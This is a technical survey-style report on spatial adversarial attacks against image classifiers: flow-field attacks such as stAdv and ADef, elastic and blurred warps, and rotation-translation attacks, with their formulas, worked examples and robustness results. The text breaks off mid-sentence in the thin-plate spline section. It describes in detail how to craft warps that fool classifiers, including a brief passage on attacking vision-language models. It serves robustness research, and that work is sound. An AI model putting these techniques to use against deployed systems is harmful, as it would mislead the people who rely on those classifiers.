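# Spatial attacks on image classifiers: flow fields, elastic warps, rotations and translations

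## What does it mean to attack an image by moving its pixels?

A spatial attack makes an image classifier err by changing where pixel values sit in an image. The attacker may rotate the image by a few degrees, shift it by a pixel or two, or stretch parts of it slightly. A person would still give the image the same label, but the classifier may not. Spatial attacks belong to the study of adversarial examples, most of which concerns adding faint noise to the pixel values instead. The field's vocabulary, standard training method and usual measure of a "small" change all come from the work on noise, and some of them suit spatial attacks poorly.

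### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which compute a score for each label and return the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct label falls relative to the others.

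*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. For images, the definition must also require that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Otherwise an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat and claim success. This requirement is hard to make precise because a rigorous definition of "visually similar" would need a formal account of human perception, as *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) points out. Researchers therefore substitute a rule that a computer can check.

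That rule is one part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the answers. The capabilities are what the attacker may change, and by how much. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across threat models. For example, a 90% success rate with rotations of up to 30 degrees is a different finding from a 90% success rate with half-pixel warps.

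For pixel noise, the usual rule limits the size of the change in an Lp norm. If $r$ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, then

$$\|r\|_p = \Big(\sum_j |r_j|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|r\|_\infty = \max_j |r_j|.$$

The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The Lp ball of radius ε around an image contains every image whose difference from it has norm at most ε. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the bounds used on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. The L-infinity bounds are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (colour photographs of 32×32 pixels in 10 and 100 classes) and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs at higher resolution. Computers store each value in an image as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight steps. The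 L2 bound on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

### Finding the noise, and training against it

A pixel-noise attacker wants the point in the ball where the loss is highest. A first-order attack looks for it by following the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction of change in the pixel values that raises the loss fastest. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to attack and to train. Starting from a random point in the ball, it repeats the step

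$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\alpha$ the step size. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity ball it simply clips each value's total change to ±ε.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At every step the trainer generates fresh attacked versions of the images and updates the network on those. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

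$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The set $S$ holds the perturbations that the threat model allows. If the loss were small for every perturbation in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed, but this guarantee would not extend to perturbations outside $S$. It also depends on solving the inner maximisation, which PGD does only approximately. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which persuaded them that other first-order methods were unlikely to do much better.

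Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step PGD attack added pixel noise within the 8/255 bound. Their wide network design scored 95.2% on untouched images after ordinary training. A later model, the most robust for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's tables, scores 93.6% on untouched images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks that also add pixel noise.

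Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack within the same threat model can lower it. Attack success rate rises as robust accuracy falls, but its denominator varies. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 45 of those 90, its robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if it covers only the 90 images the model originally classified correctly, and 55% if it covers all 100 and includes the 10 the model already got wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original image must be correctly classified, so two success rates may not be comparable even when the attacks match.

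### How a flow field moves pixels

A flow field gives each pixel of the output image a small displacement, Δu horizontally and Δv vertically. The pixel takes its new value from the point in the input image at that displacement from it. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents one of the first attacks of this kind. Its displacements point from each output pixel to its source in the input. Moving each input pixel to a new place instead would leave some output positions empty and send several pixels to others.

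The source point usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. If the source point for output pixel $i$ is $(u, v)$, and $N(u,v)$ are its four neighbours in the input, then

$$x_{\mathrm{adv}}^{(i)} = \sum_{q \in N(u,v)} x^{(q)}\,\big(1-|u-u^{(q)}|\big)\big(1-|v-v^{(q)}|\big).$$

The weights add up to one, and nearer pixels get more weight. If a point is a quarter of a pixel to the right of one pixel and level with it, that pixel contributes 75% and its right-hand neighbour 25%. The result also changes smoothly with the displacement, except for kinks where the source point crosses from one set of neighbours to the next. An attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacements and use it to increase the loss, much as PGD does with the gradient with respect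 to pixel values.

Along a single row, the formula reduces to $a + s(b-a)$ for a source point a fraction $s$ of the way from a pixel with value $a$ to its neighbour with value $b$. The pixel therefore changes by $s(b-a)$, the shift times the local contrast.

A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has a hard edge from black (0) to white (1). If every source point moves half a pixel to the right, the first pixel's source point lies between two zeros, so that pixel stays 0. The second pixel takes its value from halfway across the edge and becomes 0.5. The third pixel's source point lies between two ones, so it stays 1, as does the fourth if the program repeats the last value beyond the border. The row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.

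Shifting a sharp edge between black (0) and white (1) by half a pixel changes one pixel by 0.5, roughly sixteen times the common L-infinity bound of 8/255 (about 0.031). To stay within that bound, the edge could shift by no more than about 0.03 pixel, or half that under the ImageNet bound of 4/255. Softer edges allow larger shifts. Where neighbouring values differ by 0.1, a shift of 0.3 pixel still fits under 8/255, and in a perfectly flat region any shift fits because no pixel value changes.

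The half-pixel shift is also large in the L2 norm. Suppose a 32×32 colour image contains one such edge running from top to bottom. The shift changes one pixel in each row by 0.5 in all three colour channels, so 96 values change. The L2 norm of the change is 0.5 × √96, or about 4.9, nearly ten times the bound of 0.5.

Real attacks fall in the same range. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) searched for small deformations that fool two ImageNet classifiers. In its successful attacks, the most displaced pixel moved 0.56 to 0.60 pixel on average, and the largest change in any pixel value averaged 0.19 to 0.20. That is twelve or thirteen times the bound now customary for ImageNet, though the printed sample images look unaltered. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 grey images of handwritten digits, displacements of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels produced value changes of about 0.75, against customary bounds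 of 0.1 to 0.3. One pixel is a larger share of a 28-pixel image, so the claim that people barely notice the change is weaker there.

Any warped image can be written as the original plus some perturbation, so spatial and additive attacks differ in which perturbations their budgets allow. Most visible warps lie far outside the Lp ball, and the ball contains many images that no warp can produce, since interpolation only averages values already present and leaves a flat grey patch flat. Because neither budget contains the other, adversarial training against noise does not guarantee robustness to warps.

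The half-pixel shift in the worked example moved the edge and also softened it, because interpolation blurs. When a classifier fails on a slightly shifted image, the blur could be the cause. Whole-pixel shifts involve no interpolation, but they reduce accuracy too. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested two sizes of XCiT, a transformer image classifier, on ImageNet and let an attacker pick the worst whole-pixel shift from a grid. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller model and from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger. Their shifts are cyclic, meaning that pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other, which can leave a seam that an ordinary photograph would not have. Interpolation and border handling are thus part of a spatial threat model, even when a paper mentions them only in passing.

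### Three families of spatial attack

Spatial attacks differ mainly in how many numbers the attacker gets to choose. A rotation-translation attack has three: an angle θ and two shifts. It sends the pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre of the image, to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

An elastic warp is built to be smooth. In one common form, the attacker moves a few control points and a smooth function fills in the displacements between them. In another, the attacker blurs a rough displacement field until neighbouring pixels move together. A flow-field attack optimises a separate displacement for every pixel. *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) writes this field as an array with two numbers per pixel.

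| Attack | What the attacker sets | Numbers to choose on a 32×32 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation-translation | one angle, two shifts | 3 |
| Elastic warp from control points | two displacements per control point | 18 for a 3×3 grid of points, 200 for a 10×10 grid |
| Flow field | two displacements per pixel | 2,048 |
| Pixel noise, for comparison | one change per colour value | 3,072 |

Other geometric changes fall between the first two rows. A general affine map, which adds scaling and shearing, has six parameters, and a perspective map has eight. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use that whole range of maps in an attack that adds ordinary L-infinity noise and is therefore not spatial. They warp copies of an image while computing the noise, so that it will also fool models they have no access to.

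The families overlap. A translation is a flow field with the same displacement everywhere, as Alaifari and colleagues observe, and a rotation is one whose displacements grow with distance from the centre. So the arithmetic of the half-pixel shift applies to all three, as does the mismatch with the Lp ball. Some robustness results for one family also imply results for another, provided that one attack's budget contains the other's and the interpolation is the same. For example, rotating a 32×32 image by one degree moves its corner pixels by about 0.4 pixel. A model that withstood every flow field with displacements up to half a pixel would therefore withstand that rotation, and a one-degree rotation that fools a model is also a successful flow-field attack. A 30-degree rotation moves the corners more than eleven pixels, so robustness to half-pixel flow fields does not imply robustness to it.

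Findings about how to search carry over less easily between families. The gradient is available in every family, but Engstrom and colleagues found that following it does not reliably find the worst rotation or shift. With three parameters, an attacker can instead try a whole grid of combinations, which is infeasible with 2,048.

Measured robustness to different spatial attacks may even move in opposite directions. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against PGD noise with increasing numbers of steps, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 (photographs of everyday objects). As the training attack grew stronger, accuracy under flow-field attacks rose steadily, while accuracy under a rotation-translation attack tended to fall. Their rotation-translation attack follows the gradient over six affine parameters, the sort of search that Engstrom and colleagues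 distrust, so the fall in accuracy is less certain than the rise.

Even within the smallest family, a defense can work against some transformations and not others. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling, which averages each of a network's internal feature maps over all positions, made networks much more stable under translation. It gave them no advantage under rotation, where every model lost accuracy as the angle grew from 0 to 20 degrees. Michaeli and Soudry tested a downsampling scheme that makes a network exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. With this scheme, the smaller XCiT kept its clean accuracy of 68.4% under the worst whole-pixel shift, but its accuracy fell to 62.9% when the grid included half-pixel shifts.

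## How does a flow-field attack find its warp?

A flow-field attacker can use gradients to adjust the displacements, but optimising for misclassification alone could scramble the picture. Two algorithms from 2018 limit this distortion in different ways. In stAdv, Xiao and colleagues minimise the sum of a misclassification loss and a penalty for uneven displacement. In ADef, Alaifari and colleagues compute the smallest displacement that should move the image to the border between two labels, and repeat until the label changes.

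### stAdv: a price on uneven displacement

For an image $x$ and a flow field $f$, stAdv solves

$$f^* = \arg\min_f\; L_{adv}(x,f) + \tau\, L_{flow}(f).$$

The first term comes from an earlier pixel-noise attack by Carlini and Wagner:

$$L_{adv}(x,f) = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} g(x_{adv})_i - g(x_{adv})_t,\; \kappa\Big).$$

Here $g(x_{adv})_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$ on the warped image, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $\kappa$ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. With $\kappa = 0$, the value in all the main experiments, the term equals the best other label's lead over the target, or zero once the target leads. Only the second term then has a slope, so further optimisation tends to smooth the field until the target's lead is almost gone.

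The second term is the flow loss. It runs over every pixel $p$ and each of its neighbours $q$:

$$L_{flow}(f) = \sum_p \sum_{q\in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2 + (\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

This loss is a total-variation penalty that adds up how much the displacement differs between adjacent pixels. Suppose one interior pixel moves 0.3 pixel horizontally and 0.4 vertically while everything else stays put. Its displacement has length 0.5, so it differs by 0.5 from that of each of its four neighbours. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes the loss 8 × 0.5 = 4. If a 10×10 block makes the same move, only the 40 pairs across its edge differ, so the loss is 40, which is ten times the loss for one pixel even though a hundred pixels move. If the whole image makes the move, the loss is zero.

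The flow loss depends on the differences between neighboring pixels' displacements, not on how far the pixels move, so a uniform shift of five pixels has zero loss. The loss also penalizes a tear no more than a gentle stretch. If the displacement along a row rises from 0 to 0.5, the differences add up to 0.5 whether the rise happens in one jump or in five steps of 0.1. If Xiao and colleagues had squared the differences, the gradual rise would have added a fifth as much to the loss as the jump.

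The weight $\tau$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. At $\tau = 0.05$, moving the single pixel in the example adds 0.2 to the objective, so the move lowers the objective only if it closes more than 0.2 of the score gap. A larger $\tau$ gives smoother warps but more failures. Xiao and colleagues fixed $\tau$ at 0.05 for their main experiments. For a further set of sample images, they searched between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the value that fooled the model with the least deformation.

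The attack minimises the objective with L-BFGS, a solver that chooses each direction by estimating from its last few steps and gradients how the gradient is changing. A backtracking line search then tries a full step and shortens it until the objective falls far enough. The square root in the flow loss has no derivative where two neighbouring pixels move identically, as they do everywhere in a zero field, so a working implementation needs a tiny constant under the root.

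stAdv almost always fools undefended networks. On MNIST, it reached success rates of 99.95%, 99.98% and 100% against three networks whose clean accuracy was about 99%. On CIFAR-10, it reached 99.56% against a small residual network with 0.47 million parameters and 98.84% against a wide one with 46 million, a drop of less than one percentage point for a hundredfold increase in size.

Adversarial warps also survive mild blurring better than adversarial noise does. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct label for 45% to 50% of the warped CIFAR-10 images, whereas Xiao and colleagues cite figures of about 70% and 80% for two noise attacks. When they built the averaging step into the network and attacked the combination, the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

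It is harder to establish how far the pixels moved, because the appendix gives root-mean-square displacements without a unit: 0.05 for MNIST, 0.003 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0002 for 299×299 photographs. If the unit were the pixel, no point in a typical photograph could have moved more than about 0.06 pixel, a tenth of the largest displacement that ADef needed on images of that size. The figures may instead be fractions of the image's width.

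### ADef: the shortest step to the border

ADef adapts DeepFool, a pixel-noise attack that treats the classifier as linear in the neighbourhood of the image and takes the shortest step to the border between two labels. Let $l$ be the correct label and $k$ a wrong one, and write

$$h(x) = g(x)_k - g(x)_l$$

for the score gap, which is negative as long as the correct label leads. The attacker wants a small field $f$ for which the warped image $x^f$ has $h(x^f) \geq 0$.

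The algorithm first approximates the gap by a linear function of the displacements:

$$h(x^f) \approx h(x) + \sum_p D_p\cdot f_p.$$

Each $D_p$ is a pair of numbers: the rates at which the gap changes as the source point of pixel $p$ moves horizontally and vertically. Setting the right-hand side to zero puts the image on the border, as far as the approximation holds:

$$\sum_p D_p\cdot f_p = -h(x).$$

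This is a single equation with two unknowns per pixel, so it has infinitely many solutions. ADef takes the least-squares one, whose squared displacements have the smallest sum. That solution must be a multiple of $D$, because any part of $f$ at right angles to $D$ would add length to the field and leave the left side unchanged. Substituting $f = cD$ and solving for $c$ gives

$$f = -\frac{h(x)}{\sum_p |D_p|^2}\, D.$$

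The program then warps the image and checks the label. If the label has not changed, the program computes a new $D$ at the warped image and repeats. In each round, it can compute a field for each of several wrong labels and keep the one with the smallest maximum displacement. Alaifari and colleagues considered every wrong label on MNIST, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they targeted only the label with the second-highest probability.

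The loop ends at the first misclassification. If the loop converges to a point on the decision boundary, the attack multiplies the total field by $1+\eta$ to push the image across, where $\eta$ is 0.2 on MNIST and 0.1 on ImageNet. The attack took about four rounds on average on ImageNet and between four and seven on MNIST. It has no weight to tune because the distance to the boundary determines the size of the warp.

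### Why displacement gathers at edges

The chain rule splits $D_p$ into two factors. Summing over the colour channels $c$,

$$D_p = \sum_c \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_{p,c}}\,\nabla x_{p,c}.$$

The first factor in $D_p$ is the sensitivity of the score gap to the pixel's value, which a noise attack also follows. The second is the slope of the image at that pixel, or how fast the value changes as the source point moves. In a flat patch the slope is zero, so $D_p$ is zero and the pixel stays where it is, however sensitive the network is to its value.

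The table below works through the whole step for a row of five grey pixels. The slope at each pixel is half the difference between its two neighbours, with the end values repeated beyond the row. The classifier is linear, its sensitivities are invented for the example, and the gap starts at −0.09.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
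| Sensitivity of the gap | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| $D$ (slope × sensitivity) | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Displacement | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New value | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The squares of the entries of $D$ sum to 0.27, and 0.09/0.27 is one third, so each displacement is a third of its entry in $D$. The second pixel rises by 0.03 and the third falls by 0.03, which adds 2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.09 to the gap and puts the image on the decision boundary. An overshoot of 0.2 lengthens the displacements from 0.1 to 0.12 and raises the gap to +0.018, so the classifier picks the wrong label.

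The two end pixels have the highest sensitivity but do not move. The smallest noise that closes the same gap would change them most, by about 0.009 each. The warp changes other pixels by up to 0.03, more than three times as much, because it can act only where the image has contrast.

Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in the fields that stAdv produced. On a handwritten digit, the displacements were along the edges of the strokes, sometimes pointing in opposite directions along one edge. In a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the displacement was on the bike, whichever wrong label they targeted. The chain rule applies to stAdv's gradient too, but the flow loss makes neighbouring pixels move as well. Where those neighbours are in flat regions, their movement has no visible effect.

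In the worked row, adjacent pixels move in opposite directions, which on a real image would look ragged. ADef therefore smooths the field with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each displacement by a weighted average of those around it. Write $S$ for the filter and $\alpha = S(D)$ for the smoothed derivative. The smoothed step is

$$f = -\frac{h(x)}{\sum_p |\alpha_p|^2}\, S(\alpha).$$

The program blurs $D$ twice and rescales the result, which still solves the linear equation. Because the filter is symmetric, the product of $D$ with its double blur equals the sum of $|\alpha_p|^2$, which cancels with the denominator of the scaling factor. This is the same least-squares solution, restricted to fields the filter can produce.

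Smoothing forces the attacker to use larger displacements. With a filter of weights ¼, ½ and ¼ on the worked row, and zeros beyond its ends, $\alpha$ is 0.075, 0.075, 0, 0.075, 0.075, and its squares sum to only 0.0225. Blurring again and rescaling gives displacements of 0.225, 0.225, 0.15, 0.225 and 0.225. All five pixels now move the same way, and the largest displacement has more than doubled, because the blur cancelled opposing movements and the remaining ones must be larger to compensate.

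Alaifari and colleagues measured this drawback on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by widening the filter step by step. They counted an attack as successful if the label changed and no pixel moved more than three pixels. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | Success rate | Mean largest displacement (pixels) | Mean largest change in pixel value |
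|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 |

ADef's main result for Inception-v3 uses a filter width of one pixel. With the same width, ADef also fooled ResNet-101, another ImageNet classifier, on 99.78% of images. On MNIST, with a narrower filter, it fooled two networks on 99.85% and 99.51% of images. All these rates count only images that the network originally classified correctly.

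How far an image must be warped to cross the decision boundary depends heavily on the target label. For one handwritten 9, the largest displacement was 0.57 pixel when the attack aimed for a 4 and 2.53 pixels when it aimed for a 1. Some warped MNIST digits also began to resemble their new label, such as a 4 whose top had curled towards a 9. It is less clear that a person would still give those digits their original label, so the success rate overstates the network's error.

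### A penalty or a limit?

A success rate of nearly 100% for stAdv means that, for nearly every image, the optimiser found a warp that fooled the network and whose smoothness penalty was low enough relative to $\tau$. The success rate does not limit the size of that warp. If one network is harder to fool than another, the optimiser may settle on a more uneven field, so the two networks can show the same success rate after quite different amounts of distortion. The success rate also depends on $\tau$ and the number of solver steps. So there is no set of allowed images, fixed before the search, over which to define the network's robust accuracy.

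ADef applies its fixed three-pixel criterion only after the search has finished. If the search ends with a warp of 3.2 pixels, the attack counts as a failure, even though a search confined to three pixels might have found another warp that works. The success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker limited to three pixels could achieve. Alaifari and colleagues call the criterion rather conservative for heavily smoothed fields on large images, where a long displacement may be barely visible.

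A hard bound puts the limit into the search itself. The attacker picks a maximum displacement ε in advance and runs PGD on the flow field in place of the pixel values:

$$f^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(f^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_f L(\theta, x^{f^t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every horizontal and vertical displacement to the range from −ε to ε. The set $S$ of allowed warps is now the same for every network, and anyone can check whether a given field is in it. As with pixel noise, a better optimiser can only lower the measured robust accuracy. $S$ also provides the fixed set required for the inner maximisation in adversarial training.

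Clipping the displacements does not make the warp smooth. With a bound of half a pixel, two adjacent pixels can still sample the same source point. With a larger bound, their source points can change order, and the image folds over itself. An attacker who wants a warp that is both bounded and smooth needs a second constraint, or a field that is smooth by construction.

An attack can also set a hard limit on the unevenness of the field. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, use such a limit instead of the soft penalty because the penalty's weight may have to differ between datasets, which leaves the size of the distortion unclear. For each of the four directions to a neighbouring pixel, they take the root-mean-square difference in displacement over the whole image, and the largest of the four may not exceed 0.1.

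The formula limits an average over pixels, not each pixel separately, so a few can stray if the rest move together. On a 32×32 image, one pixel could move more than two pixels away from neighbours that stay still, and the field would remain within budget. A uniform shift uses none of the budget. The set of allowed warps is fixed, as a threat model requires, but it includes some that few people would call small.

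### One flow for all images, colour alone, or one region

Zhang and colleagues use this budget for a universal attack, in which one field has to fool the network on as many images as possible. They train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a flow field and a pattern of pixel noise. They scale both outputs to their budgets, apply them to training images and adjust the generator to raise the target network's loss. After training, the attacker can apply the same field to any new image without computing a new one. Because the field can't follow the edges of each image, its effect depends on edges happening to lie where its displacements are uneven or large.

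Their evidence for warps alone is thin, since most of the reported success rates combine flow and noise. Noise alone, bounded at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 10/255), fooled three CIFAR-10 networks on 84% to 89% of images and four ImageNet networks on 91% to 97%. Adding the flow field raised the rates to about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on ImageNet, a gain of roughly one to seven points per network. They also observed that a warp with a budget above 0.1 visibly bends straight lines.

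Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, make the warp harder to see by applying the flow field only to the image's colours. They convert the image to a format with one brightness channel and two colour channels, warp the colour channels, and convert the image back. People notice distortions of brightness more readily than distortions of colour, which is why image compression discards colour detail first. This version of the attack needs no smoothness penalty.

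Their stricter version writes each displacement as $\tanh(f')$ and optimises $f'$ without constraints. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no displacement can reach a full pixel in either direction, and no clipping is needed. This bound lowered the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 86.8% on a set of ImageNet-like photographs. Their own implementation of stAdv scored 97.3% and 98.8% on the same two sets.

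These rates leave out images with little colour (1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs) because the attack depends on the slope of the colour channels. In a grey image those channels are flat, so their slope is zero everywhere and displacing them changes nothing. A defender could exploit this by converting every input to grey, but that lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on the photographs.

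*SSTA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) confines the warp to one region of the image, which a separate network marks out by detecting the most conspicuous object. Instead of using a flow loss, it limits the norm of the flow field to a small value, on the order of 0.01. The attack enlarges the region if it hasn't succeeded after a set number of steps, and it updates the limit during optimisation. The limit therefore depends on how hard the image is to attack, which is also a drawback of a soft penalty. SSTA does keep the distortion low, with a mean squared difference from the original image of 2.1, compared with 95.7 for stAdv.

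### Newer architectures and attackers without gradients

The networks that Xiao and colleagues and Alaifari and colleagues attacked in 2018 were all convolutional, meaning they build up their features from small sliding filters. Many later image classifiers are transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with others. Liu and colleagues tested attacks on both kinds, using 1,000 ImageNet-like photographs. stAdv fooled three convolutional networks and two widely used transformers, a ViT and a Swin model, on 100% of images. Liu and colleagues' own region-limited attack also reached 100% on both transformers, and the colour-only attack reached 95% and 97%. Switching to transformers gave no protection against an attacker who has the gradients.

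Later attacks do not require access to the model's internals. *STBA* (Liu, 2025) optimises a flow field against a model that returns only its scores, estimating the gradient from a batch of sampled queries. The estimator has to be efficient because the number of queries is the main constraint in this setting.

A wrinkle attack on vision-language models, which process images and text together, also finds its warp without a gradient. In *When Surfaces Lie*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) add up ripples of three sizes around randomly placed centres to form an imaginary height map, like that of creased cloth. Each pixel is displaced in proportion to the slope of this map. A genetic algorithm searches for good values of a few parameters, such as the strength, frequency and decay of the ripples, by recombining and mutating the best candidates so far. Because the creases are placed without regard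 to the edges in the picture, the search has to find ones that happen to disturb the right contours.

They tuned the wrinkles separately against four versions of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the text label that matches it best, using 300 photographs from 30 categories. They then tested the warped images on other models that caption pictures and answer questions about them, such as LLaVA and BLIP-2. They report lower performance on classification, captioning and question answering, and a stronger effect than attacks based on shadows or lighting. The method also brightens and darkens the image along the creases, so the damage isn't due to displacement alone.

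This attack is close to the elastic family because it has so few quantities to choose. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which targets classifiers of radar images, is also close to that family. It warps the image with a spline defined by control points and uses the target model's loss to choose the warp.

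## How do elastic attacks keep a warp smooth by construction?

An elastic attack optimises either a rough displacement field, which the program blurs before using it, or the positions of a few control points, which a smooth function interpolates. The width of the blur or the spacing of the points determines how sharply the warp can bend. This avoids having to choose a weight for a penalty on uneven displacement, as well as the folding that can still occur when a flow field is clipped pixel by pixel.

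### Blurring a rough field

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, built a blurred-field attack for photographs of 224×224 pixels, using stAdv as their model. The attacker optimises a rough field $W$ with two numbers per pixel. Blurring $W$ gives the displacement field $V$, and bilinear interpolation then produces the warped image:

$$V = G * W, \qquad x' = \mathrm{Flow}(x, V), \qquad \|W(i,j)\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

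Here $G$ is a 25×25 grid of Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, and the star stands for convolution, the blurring step that ADef also uses. Each displacement is a weighted average of 625 entries of $W$, with positive weights that add up to one, so no displacement can exceed ε pixels horizontally or vertically.

The attacker runs PGD on $W$ from a random start, with a step size of ε divided by the square root of the number of steps, and clips $W$ to the allowed range. Clipping can leave $W$ jagged, but the blur that follows smooths the warp. The gradient passes back through the same blur, so the update to each entry of $W$ combines the gradients at all the pixels it affects. A uniform shift, which stAdv's flow loss does not penalize, can't exceed ε here.

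This optimisation is harder than the one for pixel noise. Kang and colleagues gave the attack 30 steps during adversarial training, against 10 for their noise attacks, and 100 steps in evaluation. They were still not confident that they had fully solved the optimisation. In the companion paper *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues raised the evaluation to 200 steps. Their results changed little when they reran their whole set of attacks with 50 steps. More steps of the same kind would therefore probably not help much, though a different search might.

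They varied ε from 0.25 to 16 pixels. They set the lower end where a model trained against the attack loses almost no accuracy, and the upper end where such a model falls below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. Training against the attack gave a best accuracy of 75.6% at ε = 4 and 22.5% at ε = 16.

### What the width of the blur decides

Two neighbouring pixels average almost the same entries of $W$, with the weights shifted by one place. Their displacements can therefore differ by at most ε times the total difference between the two sets of weights. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, that gives

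$$|V(i,j+1) - V(i,j)| \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.8\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}$$

for the horizontal and the vertical part alike. The table works this out for several widths, along with two other consequences of the construction. The third column counts the pixels that the field needs to swing from 95% of its bound in one direction to 95% in the other. The last column gives the root-mean-square displacement, per direction, when the entries of $W$ are random numbers between −ε and ε.

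| Blur width σ (pixels) | Largest difference between neighbours | Pixels needed to reverse direction | Typical displacement if $W$ is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blur) | 2ε | 1 | 0.58ε |
| 1 | 0.80ε | 4 | 0.16ε |
| 3 | 0.27ε | 12 | 0.05ε |
| 6 | 0.13ε | 24 | 0.03ε |

The source points of two neighbours in a row can change order only if their displacements differ by more than one pixel. At σ = 3 that takes an ε of about 3.8, so the attack can't fold a row at ε = 2 but could at 4, 8 or 16. The smoothness guarantee therefore depends on the ratio of ε to σ, and for any fixed blur, a large enough ε allows folding.

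A wider blur also takes away some of the attacker's most useful moves. Without a blur, the attacker can thicken a dark stroke four pixels wide by moving its two edges apart, each by the full ε. At σ = 3, each edge can move outward by only about half of ε, although both can still shift in the same direction by the full ε. So fine features keep their thickness better than their position. Kang and colleagues kept the kernel fixed and varied ε, so the evidence that a wider blur weakens an attack comes from ADef, whose success rate fell as its filter widened.

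A kernel's effect depends on the size of the image. Twelve pixels is about a twentieth of the width of a 224-pixel photograph but more than a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, across which the field could hardly bend twice. Kang and colleagues believed that their elastic attack needed full-resolution images.

### Control points and thin-plate splines

The other construction starts from a small grid of control points. The attacker chooses an offset for each point, and a thin-plate spline fills in the displacement everywhere else. The spline takes its name from a thin metal sheet pinned at a few heights, which settles into the shape that bends least. For $N$ control points $P_i$, each new coordinate is a function of the form

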